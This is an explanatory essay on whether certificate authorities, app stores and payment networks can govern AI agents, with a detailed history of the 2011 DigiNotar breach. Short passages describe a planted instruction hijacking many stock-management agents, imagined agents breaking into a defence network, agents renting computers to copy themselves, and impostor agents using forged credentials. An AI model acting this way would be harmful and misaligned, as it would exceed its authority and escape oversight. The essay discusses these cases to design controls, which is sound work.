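# Certificate authorities, app stores and payment networks as enforcers of rules for AI agents

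## What it means to govern AI agents through certificate authorities, app stores and payment networks

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person or organisation, such as browsing websites, buying goods or running code. Developers mostly try to make agents safe by training, instructing and testing them. But an agent that acts online also needs things that other organisations supply, and those suppliers can govern it from outside by attaching conditions. Three kinds of supplier have long done this to websites, apps and merchants. Certificate authorities vouch for names on the internet, app stores decide which software to offer phone users, and payment networks decide who can take money by card. Could they do the same for AI agents, and would it work?

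The case for governing AI agents through certificate authorities, app stores and payment networks is that agents need the services these provide. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, point out that an agent, unlike a chatbot, deals directly with parties other than its user, such as an airline's booking site. Those parties can refuse to deal with it. A website needs some way to tell a shopper's agent from a spammer's, so the agent needs a credential. Most people will get their agent as an app, a browser or an add-on to a chat assistant rather than write their own, so its maker needs a way to distribute it. An agent that books a flight also needs a way to pay. Chan and colleagues argue that restricting an agent's interactions limits the harm it can do, and that this can be done through "agent infrastructure", the shared systems and protocols outside the agent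 that shape its dealings with others. They compare this infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras, as distinct from driver training.

Some agents depend on these services less than others. An agent that someone downloads from a code-sharing site and runs at home doesn't need an app store, and one that only reads public web pages doesn't need a payment card. Some of the infrastructure is also very new. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists A2A and AP2 among the current building blocks. A2A is a protocol for communication between agents, and the Linux Foundation released version 1.0 in March 2026. AP2, a specification for verifying that a user authorised an agent's purchase, was only at version 0.2.

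### The three gatekeepers

Legal scholars call an organisation in this position a gatekeeper. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986), the starting point for most later work, is about parties who could prevent misconduct by withholding their cooperation, though they neither commit it nor are the main ones to profit from it.

A certificate authority (CA) issues certificates, which are signed statements that bind a cryptographic key to a name, usually a web domain. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached a bank's real site and not an impostor's. Before issuing one, the CA checks that the applicant controls the domain, often by asking them to add a specific file to the site or entry to the domain's records. For some certificates, it also checks that a company legally exists. The CA can later revoke a certificate, cancelling it before it expires. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla in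 turn decide which CAs to trust, and each keeps a list of them, called a root store, for its browser or operating system. Any of these companies can distrust a CA, after which its software stops accepting that CA's certificates.

An app store admits developers and their software. Apple and Google check a developer's identity when the developer opens an account. They then check each app before publication and at each update, using both automated scanning and human reviewers, a process called app review. The store's rules cover security, privacy, content and payment. The store's owner can reject an update, take an app down or close the developer's account. How much this harms the developer depends on what other ways there are to reach users, which vary by phone and by country.

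A card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, sets the rules that link cardholders' banks with merchants' banks, and rarely deals directly with cardholders or merchants. The issuer is the bank that gives a customer a card, approves or declines each charge, and can cancel the card. The acquirer is the bank or processor that lets a merchant take card payments. It is responsible to the network for that merchant, so it does most of the checks on who owns the business and what it sells before the merchant can join. The network carries a message about every payment, with the amount, the merchant and the type of business. The network can also fine an acquirer or make it drop a merchant. An AI agent might use this system to spend a customer's money or to collect payments for a merchant.

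### The parts of an admission rule

Certificate authorities, app stores and payment networks all apply admission rules, which are conditions for entering a system and staying in it. Regulators have used the same device. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* (2020) describes how American law obliges large firms to police other businesses. The firm must write rules into its contracts, reserve the right to inspect, and pressure or punish violators it finds. These duties include most of the parts of an admission system, which are a check at entry, monitoring afterwards, and penalties ranging from a warning or a spending cap to expulsion.

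Suppose an app store admits an agent that books travel. The entry check covers the developer and the agent's behaviour only as they were on the day of the test. Monitoring, through customer complaints or repeat tests, has to catch later changes. The penalty gives the developer a reason to care about what the monitoring finds.

This does not cover appeals, which scholars of gatekeeping have also tended to leave out. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objects that the traditional theory treats the people subject to a gatekeeper's control as a source of misconduct and pays little attention to their rights. A private gatekeeper can exercise something close to public power without the duties of a public body. Van Loo similarly worries that a badly designed scheme creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". For a developer whose whole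 business depends on one store, a mistaken expulsion with no appeal is worse than many fines a court could impose, so the rule needs an appeal process as much as an entry check.

Admission rules also differ in whether they concern who someone is (identity rules) or what they do (conduct rules). A web certificate is almost purely about identity. It shows that whoever runs the site holds the right key for that name, and a swindler who owns the domain can get one. App review is mostly about conduct. Card networks check both, since an acquirer wants to know who the merchant is and whether the goods are legal.

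For agents, Chan and colleagues separate "identity binding" from certification. Identity binding authenticates a person or company, then links that identity to the agent or its actions, as a licence plate links a car to a driver. The identity need not be public. For example, a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only for legal action. Certification would give assurance about the agent's properties and behaviour, such as what data it collects, which tools it can reach and how much autonomy the user has given it. An agent ID would hold both sorts of information for a single running copy of the agent. Two copies of the same model can serve different users with different tools and behave differently, so a shop would learn rather little about the copy it is dealing with from a certificate for the model.

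Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, distinguish "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identity ties every action of an AI to a human who may have to answer for it, much as know-your-customer rules tie bank transactions to identifiable people. Thick identity picks out the agent as a lasting unit with coherent goals of its own, so that the agent that misbehaved can be sanctioned. Thick identity is much harder to establish, since agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish. They propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs, in which every official act must carry a digital certificate unique to the company. An act without the certificate would have no legal effect. That would make a credential a condition of doing business, a much stronger requirement than web certificates impose now.

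Existing gatekeepers work almost entirely with thin identity. A party that gives its real name may still behave dishonestly, but rules about conduct depend heavily on this kind of identity. Expulsion is only an effective penalty if the expelled party cannot return under a new name, and one person with fifty false identities (the set-up for what engineers call a Sybil attack) can lose forty-nine and still operate. This is why proposals for governing agents often begin with an agent registry, a list of approved agents and their public keys that others can use to check a request. Visa's protocol for shopping agents uses one.

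### When gatekeeping works

Kraakman gave four conditions under which the law should hold a gatekeeper liable for failing to stop someone else's wrongdoing. Zittrain (2006) applied them to the internet in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*.

Gatekeepers are needed only when practicable penalties cannot deter serious misconduct. If the police can find and fine the wrongdoer, a gatekeeper is unnecessary. An agent that makes scam phone calls for an anonymous operator in another country is a better candidate for gatekeeping, because the operator has little to fear from the courts where the victims live.

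Imposing liability on gatekeepers makes sense only where their private incentives to police their systems are missing or inadequate. Mann, in *The promise of Internet intermediary liability*, thought that extra liability would add little against viruses, spam and hacking because market pressure was already driving intermediaries to fight them. Similarly, a bank that bears the loss from a stolen card has its own reason to prevent fraud, but it loses nothing if a customer's agent makes hundreds of restaurant bookings that the agent doesn't intend to keep.

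The gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer's preferences and market alternatives. A certificate authority that turns away a fraudster achieves little if another will issue the certificate. Mann saw an advantage in payment firms because their market is so concentrated that an illicit business struggles to find another way to get paid. Peer-to-peer systems weaken gatekeeping because they have no firm in the middle. Competition law has a related test. An OECD (2022) paper quotes the Belgian definition of economic dependency, which depends on "the absence of reasonably equivalent alternatives". A lack of alternatives makes a gatekeeper effective, but it also makes the gatekeeper's mistakes hard to escape.

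Gatekeepers may also be unwilling to enforce rules. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch 2017) lists the known weaknesses of the lawyers, banks and accountants who are supposed to stop corporate fraud. They may work harder at escaping liability than at preventing wrongdoing, and when several of them act on one deal, their oversight can have gaps. They also depend financially on the clients they watch. App stores that take a commission and acquirers that earn fees on each sale have the same conflict of interest.

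Finally, legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. An acquirer can check a new merchant against a list of banned ones at almost no cost. Finding out whether an agent had lied to a seller during a negotiation would cost far more. Zittrain illustrates the problem with defamation, where an online service would have to judge whether its users' posts were true.

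Kraakman also considered the burdens that gatekeeping places on innocent third parties, and he distinguished the roles a gatekeeper can play. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, a chaperone watches and influences a client over a long relationship, and a whistleblower reports what it finds to the authorities. Certificate authorities are bouncers, while app stores are closer to chaperones because they deal with a developer again at every update. Much of what people now want for agents is chaperoning, which is the expensive role.

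Kraakman's condition about private incentives needs adjusting before it is applied to AI agents, because he was writing about liability that the law imposes, while the gatekeepers here mostly act on rules they wrote themselves. For them, the question is whether the harm at issue also hurts the gatekeeper. If it doesn't, the gatekeeper may have no rule against it.

### Chokepoints and panopticons

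Kraakman's conditions do not explain why so few organisations hold these positions, or what else they can do with them. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces the concentration to how networks grow. Newcomers tend to connect where most others already are, because a connection there is worth most. A few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic, and a rival then has to persuade a large number of users to move together. The paper's examples include Visa, Mastercard and SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. SWIFT handled its first message in 1977, in 22 countries, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Banks built it to replace slow and insecure telex messages, not as an instrument of foreign policy.

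A state with authority over a hub gains two powers. The "panopticon effect" is the ability to see what passes through the hub, and so to learn what adversaries are doing. The "chokepoint effect" is the ability to cut others off from the hub or penalise their use of it. Even a state with the hub on its territory needs laws and agencies that can compel the hub to act. According to Farrell and Newman, the United States and its allies could use both effects in financial messaging as long as they agreed with each other. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information but had no domestic institutions for demanding that they cut another country off.

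Private gatekeepers can also have one effect without much of the other. A certificate authority is something of a chokepoint but hardly a panopticon, because it learns who asked for a certificate and for which name, but very little about what the site does with it. A card network is strongly both. An app store can inspect the code that a developer submits, but an agent may do most of its work on the developer's own servers, where the store can't see it. Anyone who wants to enforce a conduct rule needs both the panopticon and the chokepoint.

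### Money as the lever

The most direct argument for governing agents through any of the three is about payments. Peter Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, made it in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on the Bank's staff blog, which publishes staff members' own views and not the Bank's. The post begins with the chips used to train large models, which policymakers like as a control point because they are quantifiable, detectable and excludable, and because few companies make them. But controls on chips mainly affect how a model is made, and do less about what people later let it do.

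He argues that financial access has the same four properties. It is quantifiable because payments come in amounts. It is concentrated in a few banks, card networks and messaging services, a claim for which he relies on Farrell and Newman. It is detectable because those hubs can observe transactions, and excludable because they can block them. Rules against money laundering already work this way, and they work despite being imperfect because they only need to create enough friction.

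Denton suggests five possible controls. Regulators could require registration of any wallet that an agent controls. They could tighten the management of APIs, the interfaces through which software reaches a payment service. They could limit what an agent's wallet may pay for, or cap the number or value of its payments. Payment firms could flag unusual activity by agents and pass it up for review. Authorities could also establish in advance the power to deny service to agents in high-risk situations. People would keep their present freedom over their own money, while agents would be placed in a separate, more restricted tier. Denton calls this approach "reversible unhobbling", borrowing the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's word for improvements that make a trained model more capable without much extra computing power, such as giving it tools. Money is a tool that can be given and taken back,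 so regulators can relax the rules if the fears prove exaggerated.

The most obvious way for an agent to avoid these controls is to use cryptocurrency. Denton answers that most meaningful economic activity still runs through the regulated system, that the points where people exchange crypto for ordinary money can still be controlled, and that even decentralised networks tend to grow hubs, such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers. He adds that crypto's potential for decentralisation "should not be dismissed". His argument seems about right for an agent that has to pay ordinary suppliers, but it is weaker for one that can buy what it needs, especially computing power, from sellers who accept crypto and don't exchange it for ordinary money.

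Two other gaps look more serious than crypto. First, the controls assume that a payment firm can tell an agent's payment from a person's. Denton mentions a *Washington Post* journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. The card network presumably processed this as a grocery order on a customer's card. Registration helps only with wallets that somebody registers or that a payment firm can recognise unaided. Second, some harm involves no purchase. Arbel and colleagues open their article with an imagined household whose agents, told to speed up the internet connection, use default passwords to get into a defence contractor's network. No payment control would have stopped them, because no one in the story pays for anything. Denton's claim that AI systems without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale" therefore goes too far, though it is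 persuasive for fraud and for agents that try to rent computers to run more copies of themselves.

### Who builds the gates

Denton writes as if public authorities will decide how to use the hubs. Alan Chan, who led the work on agent infrastructure, expects companies to decide first. *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* argues that private firms will build most of this infrastructure because it makes their products worth buying. Customers want spending limits and undo buttons. Website operators want to know which agents to let in, and agent developers want their agents let in.

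Firms have less incentive to prevent harms that their customers do not feel. Chan's example of systemic risk is a group of businesses that all manage their stock with an agent from the same AI company. An attacker hijacks all the agents by planting one malicious instruction on a supplier's website. Hardly anyone chooses an agent with that risk in mind, so firms have less reason to build shared monitoring or a way to stop agents in an emergency. Similarly, American regulators standardised "circuit breakers", which halt trading during a crash, only after the crash of 1987.

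Chan also questions the infrastructure's neutrality, or how well it works for all agents, and its interoperability. A firm that blocks bots could secretly exempt some of them, and would have more reason to if it also sold its own agents. An identity that works on only one platform locks its holder in, much as a business cannot move its profile from Google Maps to Yelp. Chan saw no evidence yet of either problem and recommended that governments watch for them. The one task that clearly needs government is giving access to systems that verify official IDs, so that an agent can present one.

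Chan's restraint is reasonable for a market this young, but it fits poorly with Denton's plan. If companies place the gates where their business needs them, a regulator who arrives later inherits those gates and the gaps in what they can detect. The regulator may also inherit a gatekeeper that favours some agents over others. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of platform control, suggests a partial remedy, which is that certification can bind the platform as well as the agent. Once a user-authorised agent meets the standard, the platform can no longer exclude it arbitrarily.

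### Capture, fraud and robustness

A gatekeeping system can fail because the gatekeeper misuses its power, someone deceives the gatekeeper, or agents get through without the gatekeeper's approval. Each kind of failure needs its own test, and a system can pass one test and fail another.

Capture means that a gatekeeper's power serves a government, a company or a pressure group instead of its stated purpose. A clear example is a store owner that removes a rival's agent and uses safety as a pretext. A government's request to take down an app is harder to judge, because it may be ordinary law enforcement or an abuse of the gatekeeper's power, and the two can look identical from outside. It helps to ask whether the rule existed before the decision, whether the gatekeeper applied it to others in the same position, and whether the excluded party got a reason and a hearing.

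Fraud means gaining or keeping admission by deceiving the gatekeeper. An applicant may hide its identity, for example by using a shell company or stolen documents. A developer may also misrepresent conduct, as in a bait-and-switch, where the reviewer sees harmless behaviour and users see something else after approval. Agents make a bait-and-switch easier because much of their behaviour depends on a model and instructions that the developer can change on a server without another review.

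Robustness is how well the system keeps working when a part fails, is attacked or is bypassed. It depends on the weakest organisation that everyone else trusts, as browser makers and the Dutch government learned in 2011 after intruders broke into DigiNotar, a certificate authority. It also depends on how many ways there are to avoid the gatekeepers, and reducing that number can weaken protection from capture. If there is only one gatekeeper, an agent it expels has no alternative, but neither does a developer it treats unfairly. Adding gatekeepers gives an alternative to both that developer and the people the rule was meant to keep out.

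## DigiNotar, 2011: a certificate authority is broken into

Dutch notaries founded DigiNotar in 1998, and by 2011 it belonged to VASCO, a security company. It sold ordinary web certificates, certificates for the Dutch government's online services, and "qualified" certificates, which people used to make electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its servers to issue hundreds of certificates for names such as google.com and www.cia.gov, and someone used one of them to intercept the Gmail traffic of people in Iran. DigiNotar was bankrupt by late September. Google didn't get its certificates from DigiNotar, and probably few Gmail users in Iran had heard of it, but its mistakes could still harm them because of how browsers check certificates.

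### How a browser checks a certificate

A certificate holds a name, a public key, a serial number, a start and end date, and the issuer's signature. Only the holder of a private key can make a signature with it, but anyone with the matching public key can check one. A certificate authority normally locks away its main key, the root key, and uses it only to sign certificates for a few intermediate authorities. The intermediates then sign certificates for websites. When someone visits mail.google.com, the browser works back along this chain:

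1. The site sends its own certificate and the intermediate's.
2. The browser confirms that the name in the site's certificate matches the address and that the certificate is within its dates.
3. It checks the signature on the site's certificate with the intermediate's public key, and the signature on the intermediate's certificate with the root's public key.
4. It looks for that root in its root store. If the root is missing, the user sees a warning.
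5. It may ask the authority's status server whether the authority has revoked the certificate. The server can answer "good", "revoked" or "unknown".
6. The site signs some data from the current connection, which proves that it holds the private key that goes with its certificate.

None of these steps tests whether Google actually uses the authority. Any authority in the root store could vouch for any domain, and so could its intermediates. Mozilla's store had 54 authorities in September 2011, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. If each had an independent 1% chance of a serious break-in each year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one that year would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. Choosing the most careful authority did not protect a site owner from the other 53. Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog,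 complained after the DigiNotar break-in that too many organisations had the powers of a certificate authority and that nothing in the system limited the damage when one failed.

Domain owners can now publish a record that names the authorities allowed to issue certificates for their domains. But the authority itself checks this record before issuing a certificate, so an intruder who controls the authority's servers can skip the check.

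### The break-in

The Dutch security company Fox-IT began investigating the break-in for DigiNotar on 30 August 2011 and finished the work for the Dutch interior ministry. Its final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), reconstructs the intrusion from about 400 disk images of 265 systems.

On 17 June 2011 the intruder got into web servers at the outer edge of DigiNotar's network. One ran web software with a known security hole. Another held a configuration file with the password to a database in the office network, which the intruder used to get into that network. The servers that issued certificates were in a separate part of the network that nobody could reach directly from the internet. The intruder reached it on 1 July by tunnelling a remote-desktop connection through machines they already controlled.

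The intruder reached these servers over the network, bypassing the hand scanner, PIN lock and pair of interlocking doors that protected their room. Prins (2011) found in Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, that all the certificate servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator's login gave access to all of them. The password was weak enough to guess by brute force. The public web servers ran outdated software, and the servers Fox-IT examined had no antivirus protection.

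The last barrier was a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures without releasing the private key. It held the keys for the dozens of separate authorities that DigiNotar ran on eight servers, and an employee had to insert a smartcard to activate a key. However, many of the authorities automatically published updated lists of revoked certificates, and each list needed a signature, so their keys must have been active. The module would sign whatever the server sent it with an active key, so the intruder did not need to steal the key.

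The intruder first tried to issue certificates on 2 July and first succeeded at 13:05 on Sunday 10 July, with a certificate that covered mail.google.com and all of Google's other subdomains. By midnight the intruder had issued 283 certificates. Another 124 on 18 July and 124 more on 20 July brought the known total to 531. Of these, 344 were for domains, including those of Facebook, Skype, the CIA and the Tor anonymity network. The other 187 imitated the names of rival certificate authorities, such as "VeriSign Root CA", though Fox-IT found no sign that anyone could have used them to sign further certificates.

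DigiNotar had a routine automated test that compared the certificates its servers had issued with its office records. The test would probably have caught the intruder within a day, but it had stopped working, and staff did not restore it until 19 July. They revoked 128 certificates that day, 129 more on 21 July and 75 more on 27 July. On 28 July they learned that a computer in Iran had checked the status of a forged certificate. At the end of the month they still believed they had contained the problem, and they had not told the browser makers.

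They had missed the forged Google certificate that was used against Iranian users. From 4 August, according to Prins, the status server received a fast-growing number of queries about it. Someone was sending Iranian users to impostor servers, most likely by planting false entries in the systems that translate domain names into network addresses. The impostor servers presented the forged certificate, and most browsers accepted it because its signatures led back to a root in their store. The attacker could then read passwords, emails and login cookies. With a stolen cookie, the attacker could open the victim's mailbox without a password and use it to reset the victim's passwords on other services.

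Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 IP addresses that had queried this certificate's status, 95% of them in Iran. Most of a sample of the rest were proxies, private networks and Tor exits, which Iranians might also have been using. The number of people affected is uncertain, since several people can share one address, one person can use several, and some older browsers never sent the query. Fox-IT could make this estimate only because a status query shows the certificate authority which address is visiting which site. A certificate authority could therefore see somewhat more of people's behaviour than its main job suggests.

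The attack became public on 28 August, when a Gmail user posted on a Google forum that Chrome had blocked the site. Google had built into Chrome a list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's domains, a technique called pinning, and this check exposed the forged certificate. Google could add the check because it made both the browser and the website. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, seven weeks after the intruder had issued it.

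### Why every certificate had to go

Normally an authority can revoke its bad certificates and keep the good ones. DigiNotar couldn't, because nobody could tell which were which. It had kept its logs on the servers that issued the certificates, where the intruder had full administrative rights and had deleted records. A suspicious log entry was therefore some evidence of a forgery, but a log without one didn't show that the certificates were genuine. Hoogstraaten and colleagues suggest that the intruder could have backed up a server's database, issued certificates, and then restored the backup to remove every trace.

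Revoking a certificate requires its serial number, but the logs recorded only names. Fox-IT recovered 333 of the 531 known forged certificates and had only log entries for the other 198. The serial number of the certificate used against Gmail survived only in a deleted file. Investigators also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate, including two on the server that handled government and qualified certificates.

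Certificates that appeared to date from before the break-in could also have been forged, because DigiNotar's software may have been able to copy an existing certificate with the same serial number and dates but a different key. Fox-IT had direct evidence of forged certificates from only six of DigiNotar's authorities, but it could rule out abuse for only one, which served card payments in shops. DigiNotar said the smartcard for that authority's key had stayed in a vault throughout.

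Under the technical standard of the time, DigiNotar's status server normally answered "good" for any serial number that DigiNotar had not revoked, including one it had no record of issuing. A browser that asked about an unrecorded forgery would therefore have received false reassurance. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar switched the server to a list of known valid certificates, so that it answered "revoked" for everything else. This was a sensible emergency measure, but it could not catch a forgery that copied a genuine serial number. An attacker who controlled the victim's connection could also block the status query, and browsers mostly carried on if they got no answer.

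### Removal, and what it cost

The remaining option was to distrust DigiNotar, and at the end of August Mozilla released a Firefox update that removed its root certificate. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* gave three reasons: DigiNotar had known about forged certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, nobody knew how many there were, and attackers were using them.

At first Mozilla exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued for the Dutch government. These led back to the state's own root, and the government's computer emergency team gave assurances that the intruder had not reached them. Mozilla had no evidence of its own either way, so it relied on the government, whose online services depended on the certificates. A few days later an audit led the government to withdraw its assurances, and Mozilla ended the exemption.

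On the night of 2 September, the interior minister held an emergency press conference (van der Meulen 2013, *DigiNotar*). The state withdrew its trust in DigiNotar and installed an operational director to run it. According to IEEE Spectrum, the government told citizens to go back to pen and paper when dealing with it. Network Computing reported that the government also extended the tax deadline indefinitely. On 14 September the telecoms regulator, OPTA, ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of qualified certificates, and on 20 September a court in Haarlem declared the company bankrupt.

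The state could not expel DigiNotar all at once, though, because vehicle registration, property records and the login system for citizens also relied on its certificates. DigiNotar revoked the last of its government and qualified certificates on 28 September. Most of the others followed on 1 November, with an exception for a tax system whose operators added other protections and accepted the remaining risk. Fox-IT could not shut down two machines to examine them because their work for the tax authority was too important to interrupt.

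Distrusting DigiNotar also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. Ken Dawber, a reader of Mozilla's announcement, objected that Mozilla had acted as judge, jury and executioner. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in the root store, and that anyone who disagreed could use another browser. His second point is weak, since the other major browser makers removed DigiNotar too, and a website can't choose its visitors' browsers. But an appeal lasting several months before removing DigiNotar would have left Gmail users open to attack, so in an emergency like this one, an appeal can reasonably come after the expulsion.

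### The audits DigiNotar had passed

DigiNotar was certified at the time of the break-in. PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) had certified on 1 November 2010 that its management system met two European standards for certificate issuers. The certificate ran for three years, with a surveillance audit each year. When Schultze (2011), in *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, asked on Mozilla's security mailing list which audit had been current at the time, Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson pointed to this one.

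OPTA later concluded that DigiNotar had fallen short of one of those standards on quite a few points (Frantzen, 2011, *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates*). This doesn't prove that the auditors were careless. A management-system audit looks largely at whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them, so a company can pass with a weak password and an unpatched web server. DigiNotar might also have hidden problems from the auditors. In an earlier audit report, signed by de Bruijn (2008), PricewaterhouseCoopers had warned that errors or fraud could go undetected and that later changes could invalidate its conclusions.

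The people on Mozilla's list could not tell which explanation was right, because all they had from the audit was a one-page certificate. Schultze suggested that Mozilla should have made authorities disclose more of the audit. Lucas Adamski proposed that Mozilla stop accepting an auditor's reports for six months after a client's first compromise, for twelve after a second, and permanently after a third. This would give auditors a reason to look harder, which they otherwise lack when the companies they audit pay them. It would also punish honest auditors for bad luck, and might make them avoid the authorities that most need inspection. Disclosure seems the better idea, because it lets outsiders see what the auditor tested.

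### Why Comodo survived

Comodo, a much larger certificate authority, had suffered a similar attack in March 2011 and stayed in the root stores. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) describes how an intruder broke into a partner company that checked applicants for Comodo. On the evening of 15 March, the intruder used the partner's account to get nine certificates, most of them for login or mail pages at Google, Yahoo, Skype and Microsoft. Fox-IT found a phrase in a script at DigiNotar that had also appeared after the Comodo breach, so the same attacker may have been responsible for both.

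Comodo found the certificates almost immediately through its own checks. It revoked them, suspended the partner's account and told the browser makers. Because Comodo knew which nine certificates were bad, Mozilla could add a permanent blacklist of their serial numbers to Firefox, which it released on 22 March. The status server's records showed only two queries that didn't come from testing, both apparently from around the attacker's address.

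Mozilla later said it had treated the two cases differently because Comodo had detected, contained and reported the problem, and DigiNotar had not. That is a good reason, and it also gives other authorities an incentive to report their own failures. If Mozilla had expelled Comodo for nine certificates that Comodo itself had reported, the next authority would have been tempted to keep quiet.

Size probably also mattered. Mozilla had considered advising users to remove trust from Comodo, and recognised that this could break a significant portion of the legitimate web. Readers commented that Comodo was too big to fail. When browser makers removed DigiNotar, the security researcher Gutmann (2011) remarked that people had finally found out what it took to get a browser maker to drop an authority. The two cases can't show how much size mattered, because DigiNotar, the smaller company, also behaved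 much worse. A large authority that behaves badly would be a better test, and browser makers have since faced several.

Mozilla also said afterwards that it had been wrong to keep the Comodo attack secret until the fix was ready. It had feared that attackers would block the update. It found that Comodo had signed the certificates directly with a root key. Had Comodo used a separate intermediate for each partner, browser makers could have blocked that one partner's certificates without affecting anyone else's.

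### Certificate Transparency

DigiNotar's records could not be trusted because the intruder could edit them. After the attack, Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, which records each certificate in public logs that neither the certificate authority nor anyone who breaks into it can change. The first specification appeared in 2013. Chrome has required logging for all newly issued public web certificates since 2018, Apple followed the same year, and Firefox began enforcing it on desktop computers in 2025.

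Before an authority issues a certificate, it sends a draft to several logs, which are servers run by different organisations. The draft contains a marker that makes browsers reject it. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the entry within a set period, usually 24 hours. The authority puts these timestamps into the final certificate. In addition to its usual checks, the browser confirms that the certificate carries valid timestamps from enough recognised logs, generally two or three, and refuses the connection if it does not.

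An operator could still try to delete or alter an entry later. To make this detectable, the log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes. A hash function H turns any data into a short fingerprint, and finding two inputs with the same fingerprint is infeasible. For a log with four certificates, a, b, c and d, the calculation is (in simplified form):

- H(a), H(b), H(c) and H(d) are the fingerprints of the certificates.
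- P = H(H(a), H(b)) and Q = H(H(c), H(d)) combine them in pairs.
- R = H(P, Q) is the fingerprint of the whole log, which the operator signs and publishes.

To prove that c is in the log, the operator supplies only H(d) and P. Anyone can calculate H(c) from the certificate, combine it with H(d) to get Q, combine P with Q, and check whether the result is R. The number of fingerprints needed grows with the logarithm of the log's size, so a log of a billion certificates needs about 30. A similar proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged. If the operator removed or backdated an entry, the new fingerprint would be inconsistent with the old one.

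Domain owners, or services they hire, watch the logs for certificates that the owners did not request. If this system had been in place in 2011, any browser that enforced logging would have rejected a forged Google certificate without timestamps. A forged certificate with timestamps would have appeared in the public logs by about 11 July, where Google could have seen it. Fox-IT would also have had a list of forgeries that did not depend on DigiNotar's servers.

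Logging does not stop anyone from issuing a false certificate, and the certificate works until somebody notices it and browsers act. Google watches the logs closely, but nobody may be watching them for a small town's website. Browsers also normally accept a log's timestamp without proof that the certificate was added to the log. A log operator who conspired with an attacker could sign a timestamp and hide the entry, so browser makers want timestamps from more than one operator. The logging requirement covers only authorities in the public root stores. An employer or a government that gets its own root installed on someone's computer can still intercept that person's traffic without logging anything.

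### Forging a signature without a break-in

An attacker who can defeat the mathematics of signatures can forge certificates without breaking into an authority. RSA is one of the two families of signatures in common use on the web. In simplified form, the authority picks two large secret primes and publishes their product n and a number e. It keeps a matching number d private. To sign a certificate with hash h, it calculates s = h^d mod n, the remainder when h^d is divided by n. Anyone can check the signature by confirming that s^e mod n equals h. Whoever finds the two primes can work out d and sign certificates in the authority's name. The other family, elliptic-curve signatures, depends on a different hard problem but fails in the same way if someone solves it.

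In 2008 researchers forged a certificate by exploiting mathematical flaws in MD5, an old hash function that some authorities still used. They turned an ordinary certificate into one that could sign others. AI systems now find such weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack from July on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and it recovers keys and lets the attacker sign any message. The attack affected no production system.

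The December findings may have wider effects. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency, citing recent discoveries by AI companies, urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. On 5 December Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards.

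Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the weaknesses allow anyone to forge a certificate. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, collected early reactions, including one from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare. Prince, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Practically every web certificate uses one of the two for its signature. His advice is a good reason to prepare for forged signatures, but it isn't evidence that anyone can make one today.

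If someone could forge certificate authorities' signatures by breaking the mathematics behind them, the defences built since DigiNotar would offer limited protection. Distrusting one authority would achieve little, because the others would rely on the same mathematics. The authority would have no record of the forged certificate, and so no serial number to revoke. Certificate Transparency logs also sign their timestamps with RSA or elliptic curves, so an attacker might forge those too. Anyone who checked the log's hash tree would still find that the certificate was missing, but browsers don't normally check.

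Replacing the signature methods solves the problem only once browsers stop accepting the old ones. Until then, an attacker can present a forgery that uses an old method, even for a site that has already switched. Eight companies backed a faster transition in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Three of them, Apple, Google and Microsoft, run root stores and could set a date after which their software rejects the old signatures. HAWK shows that newer schemes can fail too, so Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats the ability to change algorithms quickly as the real measure of readiness.

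### A compromised issuer of agent credentials

The card networks' agent registries are beginning to make it possible for shops to admit any AI agent with a credential from a recognised issuer. An intruder who took over the issuer's servers could create credentials in the name of a popular shopping agent. A shop that relied on these credentials would find the signature valid and let the impostor in. The attack in Iran came to light because a person saw a warning and asked about it on a forum, but when one program rejects another's credential, there may be no person who notices and asks.

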